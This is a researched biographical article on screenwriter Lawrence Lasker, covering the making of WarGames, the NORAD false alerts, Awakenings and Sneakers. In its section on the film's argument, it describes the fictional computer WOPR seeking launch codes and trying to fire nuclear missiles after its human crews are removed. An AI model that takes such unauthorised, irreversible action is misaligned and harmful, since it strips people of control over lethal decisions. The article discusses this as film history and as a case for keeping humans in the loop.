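# Lawrence Lasker, screenwriter and producer of WarGames, Awakenings and Sneakers

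## Lasker's education, partnership and film credits

Lawrence Lasker (born October 7, 1949, in Los Angeles County) is an American screenwriter and producer. With Walter F. Parkes, a friend from Yale, he wrote *WarGames* (1983), a thriller about a teenager who breaks into the computer that controls US nuclear missiles, mistakes its war simulation for a video game and nearly starts a real war. The two later produced *Awakenings* (1990), a drama about hospital patients who revive after decades of near-paralysis, and wrote and produced *Sneakers* (1992), a comedy thriller about a team that breaks into buildings to test their security. Lasker has writing or producing credits on five feature films and one short television series, all released between 1983 and 1992. President Reagan watched *WarGames* and questioned his generals about it, and in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit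 that campaigns on nuclear and AI risk, gave both writers an award for the film.

### Education and background

Lasker grew up among film people. His mother was the actor Jane Greer, who starred in the film noir *Out of the Past*, and his father, Edward Lasker, was a businessman who also produced films. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls greeting guests and passing round hors d'oeuvres as a child at his parents' Saturday night dinner parties, which the Reagans often attended. In StarTalk's *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War*, a podcast episode he recorded with Parkes after the 2023 award, he says his parents also showed first-run movies on those evenings. This upbringing made Hollywood familiar to him, but it doesn't show that family connections sold a script. When Lasker describes how *WarGames* got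 started, he mentions a college friend and an agent, but neither parent.

Lasker graduated from Phillips Exeter Academy, a boarding school in New Hampshire, in 1967 and went on to Yale, where his father had also studied and where Parkes was his roommate. Parkes, who is about a year and a half younger, graduated in 1973. If Lasker finished in the usual four years, in 1971, they overlapped for about two years.

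Lasker's career in the years after Yale is much less clear. Parkes says on StarTalk that Lasker "had a background in journalism", and he told MovieWeb much the same in 2008, but he names no publication or article in either interview. In his own account in MEL Magazine, Lasker skips from a television documentary about the physicist Stephen Hawking, which gave him an idea for a character, to his move back to California. Lasker probably did work as a journalist, since Parkes knew him well and has said so twice, fifteen years apart, but it is unknown for whom or for how long.

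Lasker's only film work before *WarGames* seems to have been a cameo as a party guest in *The Other Side of the Wind*, which Orson Welles shot in the 1970s and never finished. Others completed it for release in 2018, which is almost certainly why AllMovie's *Lawrence Lasker* gives his active years as 1983 to 2018. He has no documented writing or producing job before *WarGames*, and Parkes's memory of the set fits that. "We were such new writers that every day, we would learn something," Parkes told MovieWeb.

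### The partnership with Parkes

Parkes had accomplished more than Lasker when the two began working together. According to Woodward's *MacDonald, Laurie, and Parkes, Walter*, an encyclopedia entry on Parkes and his wife, he majored in anthropology at Yale and then took graduate courses in documentary film at Stanford. In 1975 he directed *The California Reich*, about the American Nazi party, with Keith Critchlow as his partner. The film was nominated for the Academy Award for best documentary.

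Lasker says in MEL Magazine that he looked Parkes up after moving back to California. When Parkes asked what he was working on, Lasker described a story about a delinquent boy who was too clever for his own good. Parkes had been thinking about a similar character, "so we decided to write and produce it together". In his own interviews, Parkes also describes two separate ideas that happened to fit. Lasker remembers that Parkes already had his nomination by then, and he places most of their research in 1979, so the partnership must have begun between 1976 and 1979.

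Parkes describes the two men's habits as alike, though there is some truth in seeing one as a reporter with an idea and the other as a filmmaker with a track record. They "approached it more as reporters", he told MovieWeb, and found the story in the research and in the people they met. Each also brought useful contacts. Lasker lived close to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica long funded by the US Air Force, and met one of the film's main advisers by spending time in its library. Critchlow, a contact of Parkes's, told them that computers could communicate over telephone lines.

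Lasker and Parkes had planned to produce the film themselves, but they are credited only as its writers. The Danish Film Institute's *Wargames* names Harold Schneider as producer, and the cable channel TCM adds Leonard Goldberg. Parkes became a producer before Lasker did, on the 1985 comedy *Volunteers*. Lasker's first producing credit came two years later with *Project X*, and Parkes also produced every film Lasker produced from then until 1992.

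### Credits

| Year | Title | Lasker's writing credit | Lasker's producing credit | Parkes's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | *WarGames* | Screenplay | None | Screenplay |
| 1987 | *Project X* | Story | Producer | Producer |
| 1989 | *True Believer* | None | Producer | Producer |
| 1990 | *Awakenings* | None | Producer | Producer |
| 1991 | *Eddie Dodd* (television, six episodes) | Creator | Executive producer | Creator, writer, executive producer |
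| 1992 | *Sneakers* | Screenplay | Producer | Screenplay, producer |

Three of these titles are little known now. *Project X* stars Matthew Broderick, who had played the teenager in *WarGames*, as a young airman who trains chimpanzees on flight simulators and then learns that the Air Force plans to kill them. In *True Believer*, James Woods plays Eddie Dodd, a former radical lawyer who reopens an old murder case. Treat Williams played the same character on television in *Eddie Dodd*.

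Some references get details of *True Believer* wrong. Woodward's entry on Parkes calls it *True Believers*, dates it to 1988 and describes it as the first film that Parkes and MacDonald produced together. The entry never mentions Lasker, who had been Parkes's partner, even where it covers *WarGames* and *Awakenings*.

The credits in the table are evidence of different things. A screenplay credit on a Hollywood film is the most reliable, because the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, has rules about how much a person must contribute to receive one and arbitrates when writers disagree. Lasker's screenplay credits on *WarGames* and *Sneakers* are therefore good evidence that he wrote a substantial part of each, but they don't show which part, because two people who write as a team share one credit however they divided the pages. A writer whose contribution falls below the Guild's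 threshold gets no credit.

TCM lists four people under screenplay for *WarGames*: Lasker, Parkes, Walon Green and William A. Fraker. Fraker was the cinematographer, so his name there looks like a plain mistake. Green was an established screenwriter who had co-written *The Wild Bunch*, and he may well have worked on the script. But the Danish Film Institute and the Academy's list of nominees name only Lasker and Parkes as writers.

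The Christian Science Monitor's 1992 article *Caper-Comedy Flirts With the ‘Hyperreal’* credits the screenplay of *Sneakers* to Lasker, Parkes and Phil Alden Robinson, who also directed, and Widescreen Review lists the same three writers. Accounts of how they shared the work differ in emphasis. Rosenbaum (1992), in *Sneakers*, treats it as Robinson's film, made with help from two producers who collaborated on the script. According to JoBlo's *Sneakers (1992)*, Lasker and Parkes came up with the idea, then asked Robinson, a friend, to work on it while they were busy with another film they had been hired to write. Both accounts can be true, and the shared credit doesn't show who wrote most of the script.

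JoBlo's version leaves the other film unidentified. Lasker has no screenplay credit between *WarGames* and *Sneakers*, so it was either *Project X*, for which he received a story credit, or a film on which he was never credited.

A story credit goes to whoever devised the plot, even if someone else wrote every scene and line of dialogue. On *Project X* Lasker shares the story credit with Stanley Weiser, who wrote the screenplay, so Lasker helped devise the plot but probably wrote little or none of the finished script. "Creator" is a rough equivalent in television, and for *Eddie Dodd* it means that Lasker and Parkes devised the series. They can't have invented the lawyer on their own, because the character came from *True Believer*, which Wesley Strick wrote.

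Producing credits are the vaguest. Woodward lists a producer's tasks as reading scripts, hearing pitches, setting budgets, arranging finance, finding locations and planning the marketing, and a producer might do all of these or mostly one. Parkes told MovieWeb that about 80 percent of his own work as a producer was developing scripts. As a writer, Lasker plausibly worked the same way, so he may have shaped *True Believer* and *Awakenings* a good deal without a writing credit, though his producing credits can't confirm it. Lasker was also credited as "executive producer" on *Eddie Dodd*. In television, that credit often goes to the people who run the series or sold the idea for it, while in film it frequently goes to people who supplied money or rights.

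### The two Oscar nominations

Lasker has two Academy Award nominations, one for writing and one for producing. Short biographies often mention only the first.

Lasker shared the nomination for *WarGames* with Parkes, in the category for a screenplay written directly for the screen. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *The 56th Academy Awards* dates the ceremony to April 9, 1984, and lists Horton Foote as the winner for *Tender Mercies*. The other nominees were Lawrence Kasdan and Barbara Benedek for *The Big Chill*, Ingmar Bergman for *Fanny & Alexander*, and Nora Ephron and Alice Arlen for *Silkwood*. *WarGames* was also nominated for Fraker's cinematography and for its sound, but won none of the three awards.

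Lasker's second nomination was for *Awakenings* as Best Picture, an award the Academy gives to a film's producers. According to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *The 63rd Academy Awards*, the prize went on March 25, 1991 to Jim Wilson and Kevin Costner for *Dances With Wolves*. *Ghost*, *The Godfather, Part III* and *Good Fellas* also lost. *Awakenings* lost its two other nominations, for Robert De Niro as leading actor and for Steven Zaillian's adapted screenplay. Only Zaillian was nominated for the writing, so any work Lasker did on the script was as a producer.

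### After 1992

*Sneakers* is the last film on which Lasker has a writing or producing credit, and the last he made with Parkes. By the time it came out, Parkes also had a partnership with MacDonald, whom he had married in 1983. In 1991 they had founded a production company, Aerial Pictures, which was based first at Columbia Pictures and then at 20th Century Fox. Lasker has no credit on *Birdland*, a television series that Parkes helped create and that ran for seven episodes in 1994.

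In the same year Steven Spielberg, who knew Parkes and MacDonald socially, hired the couple to head his production company, Amblin Entertainment. A few months later Spielberg founded the DreamWorks studio with David Geffen and Jeffrey Katzenberg, and Parkes and MacDonald took charge of its film division. They also continued to produce films, including *Men in Black* (1997), *Minority Report* (2002) and *Catch Me If You Can* (2002). According to Woodward, by 2002 the couple had made more than two dozen films, which had grossed about $4.3 billion worldwide. In 2005 they returned to running their own production company, and Parkes later co-founded a virtual-reality business, Dreamscape Immersive.

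Lasker has no comparable credits. When NBC ordered a script for a television version of *Sneakers*, the report carried by IMDb named Parkes and MacDonald as executive producers and mentioned Lasker only as a writer of the original film. Neither Lasker nor Parkes was involved in *WarGames: The Dead Code*, a sequel released straight to video in 2008. Parkes told MovieWeb that the rights holders had gone ahead without telling either writer or John Badham, who directed the original, and that he heard about it only because an assistant saw it mentioned online.

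Lasker and Parkes seem to have stayed on good terms. They went together to a lunch at Google to talk about *WarGames*, and Parkes says on StarTalk that people have brought the pair many ideas for sequels over the years. Neither man mentions a break between them or explains why Lasker's credits stop, whether in that conversation, in MEL Magazine's oral history or in Parkes's MovieWeb interview, and no explanation is on record elsewhere. The missing credits don't prove that Lasker stopped writing, since studios routinely pay for scripts they never film.

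## How Lasker and Parkes researched and wrote WarGames

*WarGames* began as a story about an ailing scientist and a gifted boy. Lasker and Parkes added the computers, the hacking and the missiles during their research, and several of these additions can be traced to a particular adviser. Most of the evidence is what the writers and one of their advisers, Lewis, recalled decades later. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells part of the story in his history of cyber war, *Dark Territory* (2016). Official records also survive for some of the events at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile and air attack.

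### The scientist, the boy and the video game

The scientist was Lasker's idea. He told MEL Magazine that the television documentary about Stephen Hawking made him wonder what would happen if Hawking worked out the unified field theory, a single account of the forces of nature, but his illness left him unable to express it. Such a man would need a protégé who could more or less read his mind.

The protégé combined Lasker's clever delinquent with a similar boy Parkes had in mind. On StarTalk, Parkes says his version came from a book about a middle-class family, in Kansas he thinks, whose child turned out to be a genius. He talks about how hard it was for the child to grow up with that intelligence but doesn't mention delinquency, so the protégé's taste for trouble may have come from Lasker.

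The boy and the dying scientist still had no reason to meet. A week after the writers got a deal for the script, Lasker called the Stanford Research Institute, whose press officer arranged about five meetings for them. At the last one, Peter Schwartz, a futurist, asked whether they knew what the video game company Atari was doing. He said that the military was trying to piggyback on Atari's work, and that this was where the two characters could "hook up". In the finished film, the scientist has written war simulations for the military, and the boy mistakes one of them for a commercial game.

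### Finding a way into the computer

The writers still needed a way for a teenager in his bedroom to reach a military computer. Lasker said Critchlow's tip about telephone lines was "what made it click". Kaplan doesn't mention Critchlow and says a hacker friend told the writers about war dialing, then also called demon dialing. In war dialing, a computer uses a modem, which connects it to the telephone line, to call every number in an area and let each one ring twice. If another modem answers, the computer records the number so the hacker can call back.

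Critchlow and the hacker probably taught Lasker and Parkes different things. Critchlow could have told them that a home computer could make phone calls, and the hacker showed them how to find computers worth dialing. Kaplan doesn't name the hacker, but the most likely candidate is David Scott Lewis, a member of a computer club at UCLA, because he says he did a lot of war dialing as a teenager.

Lewis told the journalist Dennis Fisher, in *Q&A*, that he met the writers through a secretary at the William Morris talent agency, probably in 1978 or 1979, when he was in college. He took Lasker to a meeting of computer hobbyists in Santa Ana and showed Parkes how to hack, which he thinks was the first real hacking either of them had seen. He also suggested a plot about laser weapons in space, which they dropped. The writers would call him when they were stuck on a scene. Once they asked how to make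 a computer play against itself, and Lewis told them to set the number of players to zero, which the film's hero, David Lightman, does at the climax.

Lewis told Fisher that David was based more on him "than anyone else by far" and even repeats some things Lewis said. Lasker says only that some of what David does comes from what Lewis did. When MovieWeb asked Parkes in 2008 whether the hero had a real-life model, he said no and described David as an "amalgamation of kids we met". He also dismissed a rumor that the model was Kevin Mitnick, who later became famous as a hacker.

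Lasker's version fits the evidence best. The writers had already thought of their brilliant misfit when they met Lewis, who remembers them looking for a boy who had won a science fair and would become Hawking's protégé. Lewis mainly contributed the hacking. He says that David was darker in the original screenplay and that the film captured Lewis's own personality better. But the lighter David owes a lot to the director, John Badham, and the actor, Matthew Broderick, and Lewis had little to do with the film by the time they were making it.

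### Willis Ware and the open line

War dialing would work only if NORAD's computer had a telephone line, so the writers asked their adviser Willis Ware, a computer scientist, whether it did. Lasker remembers meeting Ware through RAND's library. Kaplan's account, which could also be true, is that Lasker called RAND's public affairs officer, who put him in touch with Ware.

In 1967 Ware had written a paper warning that once many people could use a computer from unprotected places, anyone with the right skills could get into the network and roam through it. He was especially worried about machines that held both secret and ordinary files, because a spy who got into the ordinary files might find a back door (a hidden or neglected way in) to the secret ones.

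Ware told the writers that NORAD's computer was supposed to be closed to the outside. But he said some officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a connection open, so anyone who dialed the right number could get in. Lasker and Kaplan agree that Ware said this. Their accounts are weaker evidence that it happened at NORAD, since Kaplan cites no officer who left a connection open and no record of such a line.

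The film also uses a second kind of back door. The open line gets David only to a password prompt. To go further he needs "Joshua", a secret password that the program's creator left in it. He works it out by researching the creator's life in a library.

Accounts of Ware's work at NORAD vary. On StarTalk, Lasker and Parkes credit him with designing its computer system. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that Ware had designed some of the systems there, and Kaplan writes that he had "helped design the software program". Kaplan's claim is the most modest and, because Ware spent his career at RAND, the easiest to believe, though Kaplan doesn't identify the program or explain what Ware did on it.

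### General Hartinger and the human in the loop

Lasker pestered Duncan Wilmore, an Air Force public information officer, until Wilmore let the writers join a VIP tour of NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. (Wilmore later played a small part in the film.) The real command center was much less exciting than the one in the film. As they were leaving, James Hartinger, the commanding general, put his hands on their shoulders and said he understood they were writing a movie about him. When Parkes worried about getting back to the hotel, Hartinger said he had 50,000 men who could take Parkes there.

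Lasker told MEL Magazine that General Hartinger said over drinks that he loved the film's message, "don't get humans out of the loop". Hartinger complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to speed things up by removing people, and said he slept well knowing he was in charge. Lasker and Parkes based the film's General Beringer on him.

Hartinger's approval is known only from the writers' accounts, but it is plausible because he had good reason to distrust his computers. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, blamed poor management and unsuitable computers for the system's failure to meet the growing demands of missile warning.

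### The film's argument about automation

In the opening scenes, Air Force crews are ordered to launch nuclear missiles in a drill that seems real, and many of them refuse to turn their keys. John McKittrick, who runs NORAD's computers, concludes that people are the weak point and persuades the government to replace the crews with a computer called WOPR, which plays simulated wars continuously and learns from them. Parkes told MovieWeb that he explained the scene to Dabney Coleman, who played McKittrick, by saying that the officers believe in a human chain of control, while McKittrick sees the computers as an extension of himself.

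David reaches WOPR while dialing every number in Sunnyvale, California, looking for a game company. Using the password, he starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, and NORAD's officers mistake the simulated Soviet attack on their screens for a real one. The game continues after David disconnects, because Joshua, the program inside WOPR, can't distinguish a simulation from a war. Stephen Falken, who created the program and named it after his dead son, persuades the general to wait before retaliating. When people at bases that should have been destroyed answer their telephones, the officers realize there was no attack.

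WOPR then tries to find the launch codes and fire the missiles itself. With the crews gone, nobody in the silos can refuse, and switching the computer off would also trigger a launch. David and Falken get it to play tic-tac-toe, which always ends in a draw if both sides play well, against itself. After many draws, it simulates all its plans for nuclear war, finds that none has a winner, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play".

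The argument is most convincing before the ending. A person can doubt an order or a screen and check it against something else, as the crews try to do in the drill and the officers do when they call the bases. But only a machine capable of learning can stop the war, so the ending is more favorable to computers than the slogan about humans in the loop suggests. The film also leaves McKittrick's original problem unsolved. A threat to retaliate deters nobody if the enemy expects the crews to refuse, and the story doesn't explain how to keep the threat credible while leaving the crews free to refuse.

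In an interview quoted by TCM, Badham said that the more authority people delegate to computers, the more they abdicate. Lasker's stated message was narrower and concerned nuclear weapons.

The nearest real counterpart to WOPR was Perimeter, a Soviet system developed in the 1980s. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes it as able to launch a semi-automatic strike if nuclear bombs were exploding and contact with the leadership had been lost. Even then, a few officers in a bunker had to set off the launch.

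### The false alert on the evening news

Lasker says a news report ended his and Parkes' worry that their plot was far-fetched. On StarTalk, he recalls that they were working in his Santa Monica apartment, asking each other whether anyone would believe it, when he turned on the CBS Evening News. Walter Cronkite was reporting that "for three minutes yesterday" the United States had been on full nuclear alert because of a simulation tape left in a computer. Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames* tells a similar story, in which Parkes was the discouraged one and Lasker turned off the set and told him to keep working.

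The simulation is probably the one that caused a false alarm at NORAD on November 9, 1979. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the incident in a memo to President Carter, and the White House aide William Odom (1979) recommended in *NORAD False Alarm* that Carter read it. A test scenario had entered NORAD's live warning display by mistake and showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Within about a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They ruled out an attack in less than six minutes.

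The press attributed the failure to a "tape." The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because software for testing the computers had passed into the regular display for reasons nobody could explain. Hartinger (1980), newly in command, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

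The three minutes in Lasker's story could come from either of two false alerts. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives that figure for how long the test data reached the live system, and says NORAD took eight minutes to rule out an attack, rather than Brown's six. The Christian Science Monitor's *US computer goof alerts planes for Soviet 'attack'* (1980) reported that another false alert, on June 3, 1980, also lasted three minutes. That alert lasted about half an hour, according to a memo from Brown to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced it to a faulty chip and found no simulation involved. Lasker may have combined the two reports, but the main event in his story is almost certainly the November alert.

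NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) reports that defense officials disclosed the November alert the day after it happened, which fits the word "yesterday." But the disclosure came on a Saturday, and Cronkite read the news on weeknights, so Lasker has probably misremembered either the newsreader or the day.

He also makes the alert sound more dangerous than it was. On StarTalk he says that someone caught the mistake "before we volleyed our missiles back", but Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Brown was reassured that human judgment could override the computers. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. He argues that officials might have reacted more drastically if the alert had coincided with a Soviet missile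 test or a political crisis.

Lasker's story implies that he and Parkes already had a plot in which the military mistakes a simulation for an attack before the November alert. News of the alert gave them the confidence to go on with it. The Air Force Historical Foundation, however, says that the alert inspired *WarGames*, which it misdates to 1980.

The alert also helps to date the script. Lasker puts most of the research in 1979, while Kaplan says the pair were writing in 1980 and still unsure whether an outsider could telephone a military computer. If the broadcast was in November 1979, they had their main plot by then. But they can't have finished their research, because Hartinger took command of NORAD only in January 1980, according to the U.S. Air Force's *General James V. Hartinger*. They probably began research by 1979 and continued into 1980, writing as they went. Lewis's memory is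 less help. He told MEL Magazine that he met them around the time of Reagan's "Star Wars" plan for missile defense, but Reagan didn't announce the plan until March 1983, a few months before the film came out.

### From Brest to Badham

Leonard Goldberg, the executive producer, had trouble selling the script. He recalls in Mental Floss that studio executives asked him whether it was science fiction, and he told them it was "probably science fact". The project was at Universal for a time, but JoBlo's *WarGames (1983) Revisited* reports that Universal wouldn't spend more than $8 million. United Artists gave it $12 million and hired Martin Brest, who had just made *Going in Style*, to direct.

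Brest wanted a darker thriller than Lasker and Parkes did, and they argued about the story as they worked on a second draft. One day he ended a phone call by telling them to try it their way. Parkes thought that if Brest had stopped fighting them, they were fired. Their agent called about half an hour later to confirm it. They finished the draft anyway and sent it in, but nobody read it.

The studio then replaced Brest as well. According to Goldberg, executives found his footage simple and unexciting, though Brest has since blamed a dispute with a producer over control of the film. TCM says he was replaced after twelve days of shooting. Brest remembers three weeks, which is close to that if the crew worked five days a week.

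Badham took over and thought the shooting script was too long and had too many contributors. The number of contributors makes it more likely that Walon Green, whom TCM lists among the screenwriters, did some of the rewriting. Badham called Lasker to ask if there was another version, and Lasker told him about the unread draft. Badham thought it was "by far the best" and asked Goldberg to bring the writers back. Without that call, much less of Lasker and Parkes's work might have reached the screen, and they might not have been nominated for an Oscar.

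Others also shaped the film. Badham kept at least two scenes that Brest had shot, including David's visit to two fellow computer enthusiasts for advice. He also wanted a quiet moment between David and his friend Jennifer before the climax, and Tom Mankiewicz, who had worked on *Superman*, wrote one in a day. The actors improvised too. Barry Corbin, who played General Beringer, came up with the general's offer to "piss on a spark plug" if it would help.

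David changed the most. Parkes says the boy in the original draft was edgier and more alienated, and that he and Lasker may have been writing toward a false stereotype of computer enthusiasts. He thinks Broderick's charm helped the film enormously. Some of the technical detail was also cut. Lewis remembers the first screenplay as much more thorough about hacking, and says the director decided that audiences of the time wouldn't understand what the characters were talking about.

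*WarGames* opened in the United States on June 3, 1983. It grossed about $79.6 million in the US and Canada and $45 million elsewhere, together more than ten times its budget, though cinemas kept a large share of that. TCM ranks it fourth at the American box office for the year, while other lists rank it fifth. The rankings may differ because *Terms of Endearment* opened in November 1983 and earned much of its money in 1984.

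## Producing Awakenings and Sneakers

Lasker and Parkes began work on *Awakenings* and *Sneakers* before *WarGames* reached cinemas. Each film took about eleven years from first approach or idea to release, and the best evidence of Lasker's work as a producer comes from those years of development.

### Oliver Sacks and the film rights

In 1966 the neurologist Oliver Sacks started work at Beth Abraham Hospital in the Bronx. About eighty of its patients had survived an epidemic of sleeping sickness in the 1920s, and many had been motionless for decades. In 1969 he gave them L-dopa, a new drug for Parkinson's disease that the brain converts into dopamine, a chemical it needs for movement. One woman, Lola, showed no change until the dose reached a critical level. Then she got up, rushed down the corridor and began talking to the nurses.

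Within months many patients froze again or developed bizarre movements and passions. In *Awakenings Revisited*, the text of a talk about the book and the film, Sacks (1992) explains that the disease had destroyed perhaps 99 percent of the patients' dopamine systems, so the drug's effect depended entirely on the remaining 1 percent. Most eventually reached a compromise, with many good hours a day. His book *Awakenings* (1973) tells the stories of twenty of these patients.

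In a first-person account that the Greek bookseller Public carries in translation, Sacks says Parkes and Lasker approached him in 1979, having read his book a few years earlier in an anthropology course at Yale. They visited the hospital and met many of the patients, and he agreed to let them develop a script.

The Yale story can't be quite right for both men. The book came out in the year Parkes graduated, so he could only just have read it as a student. Lasker, who had probably left by then, may well have heard about it from Parkes.

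What Sacks agreed to in 1979 is also uncertain. In a 2011 interview, *Being approached to make a film about Awakenings*, he mentioned a "long dormant option", a contract that reserves the film rights for a producer for a limited time. But when the journalist Lawrence Weschler wrote to him in the fall of 1980 with his own idea for a film, Sacks replied that there had been occasional interest in the book but nothing definite, and that he was open to discussing it, according to Weschler's *The Road to Oliver Sacks*. Sacks may have forgotten the option, it may have lapsed, or Lasker and Parkes may have had only his informal consent at that stage and signed a contract later. The last seems most likely, because Sacks remembered his answer to Hollywood as "well, OK" and said he hadn't thought much about it.

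### A script that Sacks hated

Sacks heard nothing more for seven or eight years. Then, probably in 1986, both producers brought the screenwriter Steven Zaillian to see him. Zaillian's script arrived on a Halloween night, the day before Sacks was due to meet Peter Weir, an Australian director who wanted to make the film.

Sacks hated the script, though he gave different reasons at different times. In his 1991 talk he said he was especially worried by a character called Dr. Sacks. In the account Public carried, the worst part is an invented subplot in which the doctor falls in love with a patient. In 2011 he called the whole script melodramatic and joked that its arrival on Halloween had colored his reaction. He complained so fiercely that Weir said he could hardly make a film when the author hated the script. Weir also foresaw "shoals and reefs" in the project, and withdrew.

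Sacks dated that Halloween to 1987 in one account and 1988 in another. The earlier year is more plausible, because filming began in October 1989 and a script delivered in late 1988 would have left less than a year for Weir to drop out, the writers to revise it and a new director to cast the leads.

After Weir left, Zaillian, Parkes and Lasker spent about a year reworking the script, trying to make it truer to the book and to the patients' experiences. This is the clearest evidence of Lasker's work on *Awakenings*, and it shows that he helped shape a screenplay credited only to Zaillian, though Sacks doesn't separate Lasker's suggestions from Parkes's. The revisions removed the romance Sacks had objected to. In the finished film, the patient Leonard becomes attached to a woman who visits her father in the hospital, and the doctor eventually asks a nurse out for coffee. In 1989, Sacks still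 thought too many of the subplots were made up.

The new director was Penny Marshall, a former sitcom star whose comedy *Big* had just been a hit. In a New York Times Magazine interview quoted by TCM, she said the screenplay had been "collecting dust" because it was too dark and depressing, and that she couldn't help lightening it. TCM also says 20th Century Fox was reluctant to commit until Marshall persuaded her friends Robin Williams and Robert De Niro to play the doctor and Leonard. It doesn't explain why Columbia Pictures released the film instead. Lasker and Parkes had found the book and developed the script, but Marshall's cast seems to have got the film made.

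### Sacks on the set

The crew filmed from October 1989 to February 1990, mainly at a working psychiatric hospital in Brooklyn. Sacks had accepted that the film would not be "his" and became an adviser. He taught the actors how to shake, freeze and drool, but Marshall disliked the drooling and left it out. Sacks also asked for the doctor to have a different name beginning with S, so the character became Malcolm Sayer.

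Williams studied Sacks so closely that one day, as they chatted in the street, he was standing exactly like him, Sacks recalled in *Robert De Niro and Robin Williams visit me for Awakenings*. They agreed that Williams needed some distance to create a character of his own. In a passage from the book's appendix reprinted in *Footnote of the Month* (2010), Sacks describes the resulting character as neither Williams nor himself.

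While demonstrating a test of balance, Sacks pulled De Niro gently backward, and the actor toppled onto him like a dead weight, as a patient without normal reflexes would. For a moment Sacks thought De Niro had suffered some neurological disaster. Lillian, the last survivor of the hospital's sleeping-sickness patients, came to the set to play a scene with De Niro. She looked him over and gave Sacks a tiny thumbs-up. Marshall later cut her scene, along with one in which Sacks played Father Christmas.

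Sacks's recollections of the set are about Marshall, the actors and the patients. He doesn't describe either producer at work, so Lasker's part in the filming remains unknown. Marshall was also one of three executive producers, who may have handled much of the daily business.

### Money and sentiment

*Awakenings* cost $29 million and grossed $108.7 million worldwide, slightly less than half of it in the United States and Canada. Lasker and Parkes shared the film's Best Picture nomination. Zaillian and Sacks won the Scriptor Award (Los Angeles Times, *MOVIES*, 1991), which a group supporting the University of Southern California's libraries gives for adaptations.

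Many critics admired the acting in *Awakenings* but disliked the film's sweetness. The Los Angeles Times' *Well-Meaning but Tired ‘Awakenings’* called it a "grade-A tear-jerker" and complained that its patients resembled treasured pets. The reviewer pointed out that Leonard in the book is a fiercely eloquent intellectual. In the film he quotes Rilke while still frozen but shows almost no interest in the arts once awake. Rosenbaum (1990), in *Awakenings*, objected to the focus on a single patient and to scenes that seemed designed to repeat the success of *Rain Man*. Pulver (1991), comparing book and film for the Scottish magazine The List, thought Hollywood had imposed its own vision "to the point of travesty".

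Others liked Awakenings much more. Roger Ebert gave it four stars out of four, and audiences polled by CinemaScore gave it an A. The Academy nominated the film but not its director, Marshall. Levy writes that many critics saw this as sexism, while some thought neither she nor the film deserved a nomination.

Sacks's view was between those of the two camps. He found the film "softened and sweetened" in places but full of power, and he felt it had granted the patients' wish to have their story told. He noted that fifteen patients wake in a single night on screen, whereas in reality eighty woke over three weeks. More seriously, the film ends with the relapses of 1969 and leaves out the partial recovery that most of the patients made afterward. A very long early version included a second awakening, which ended with Leonard throwing his L-dopa into the East River. The film softens the illness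 but makes the treatment look like more of a failure than it was.

### From WarGames to Sneakers

Lasker and Parkes had the idea for *Sneakers* in 1981, while researching *WarGames*. On StarTalk, one of them describes the film's subject as "tiger teams", which organizations hire to find weak points by breaking into their buildings or computers without the staff's knowledge. Security firms now call this penetration testing. The heroes of *Sneakers* do it for a fee, unlike David Lightman, the hero of *WarGames*, who breaks into systems for fun.

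Robert Redford plays Martin Bishop, a hacker in hiding since the 1960s who runs such a team in San Francisco. Two men claiming to work for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, offer to clear his record if he steals a black box from the mathematician Gunter Janek. The team gets the box and finds that it can open the country's most secure computer networks. The men actually work for Cosmo, Martin's old hacking partner, who wants to erase all records of wealth so that nobody is rich or poor.

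Lasker and Parkes wrote the *Sneakers* script with Phil Alden Robinson over nine years and more than thirty drafts, according to JoBlo. In early versions the main female character, Liz, worked at a bank. Lasker and Parkes thought it took too long to establish her, so she became Martin's former girlfriend. They drew on real people, as they had for *WarGames*. John Strauchs, a former CIA officer who founded a security company, was the model for Sidney Poitier's character. The NSA chief, Bernard Abbott, takes his surname from Robert Abbott, a computer security expert who advised on the film.

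Accounts differ on how Robinson came to direct *Sneakers*. According to JoBlo, he didn't want to, but his collaborators talked him into it after *Field of Dreams* (1989) made him powerful enough to get the film produced. In the other account, Redford joined first, and Robinson, who had little interest in the project, signed on to work with him. Both could be true if Robinson had been helping with the script for years but hesitated to direct it. JoBlo adds that the project started at Paramount and moved to Universal, which had made *Field of Dreams*, so Robinson's success probably helped with the move too.

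Some of the drafts survive. The Margaret Herrick Library's *Phil Alden Robinson scripts* catalogs seven linear feet of his papers, including material for *Sneakers*. Comparing those drafts would be the best way to learn what Lasker and Parkes had written before Robinson joined them and what he changed.

### The box and the factoring problem

In the film, the team's blind sound expert explains that codes rest on mathematical problems too hard to solve without a key. The computer scientist Fortnow, in his article on the film, *Sneakers* (2004), assumed that the box contained a fast method of factoring, or finding the smaller numbers that multiply to make a larger one. He was almost certainly right, since Lasker asked for a lecture on that subject.

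Multiplying two prime numbers, which have no divisors except themselves and 1, is easier than finding them from their product. Multiplying 59 by 83 gives 4,897 in one step. The simplest way to find the two primes from 4,897 is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn until one goes in exactly, which first happens at the seventeenth attempt, with 59.

RSA, an encryption system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, relies on this difference. Suppose the owner of those two primes publishes 4,897 together with a second number, 3. To encrypt the secret number 20, someone cubes it to get 8,000, divides by 4,897 and sends the remainder, 3,103. The owner recovers 20 by raising 3,103 to a secret power, 3,171, and again taking the remainder after dividing by 4,897.

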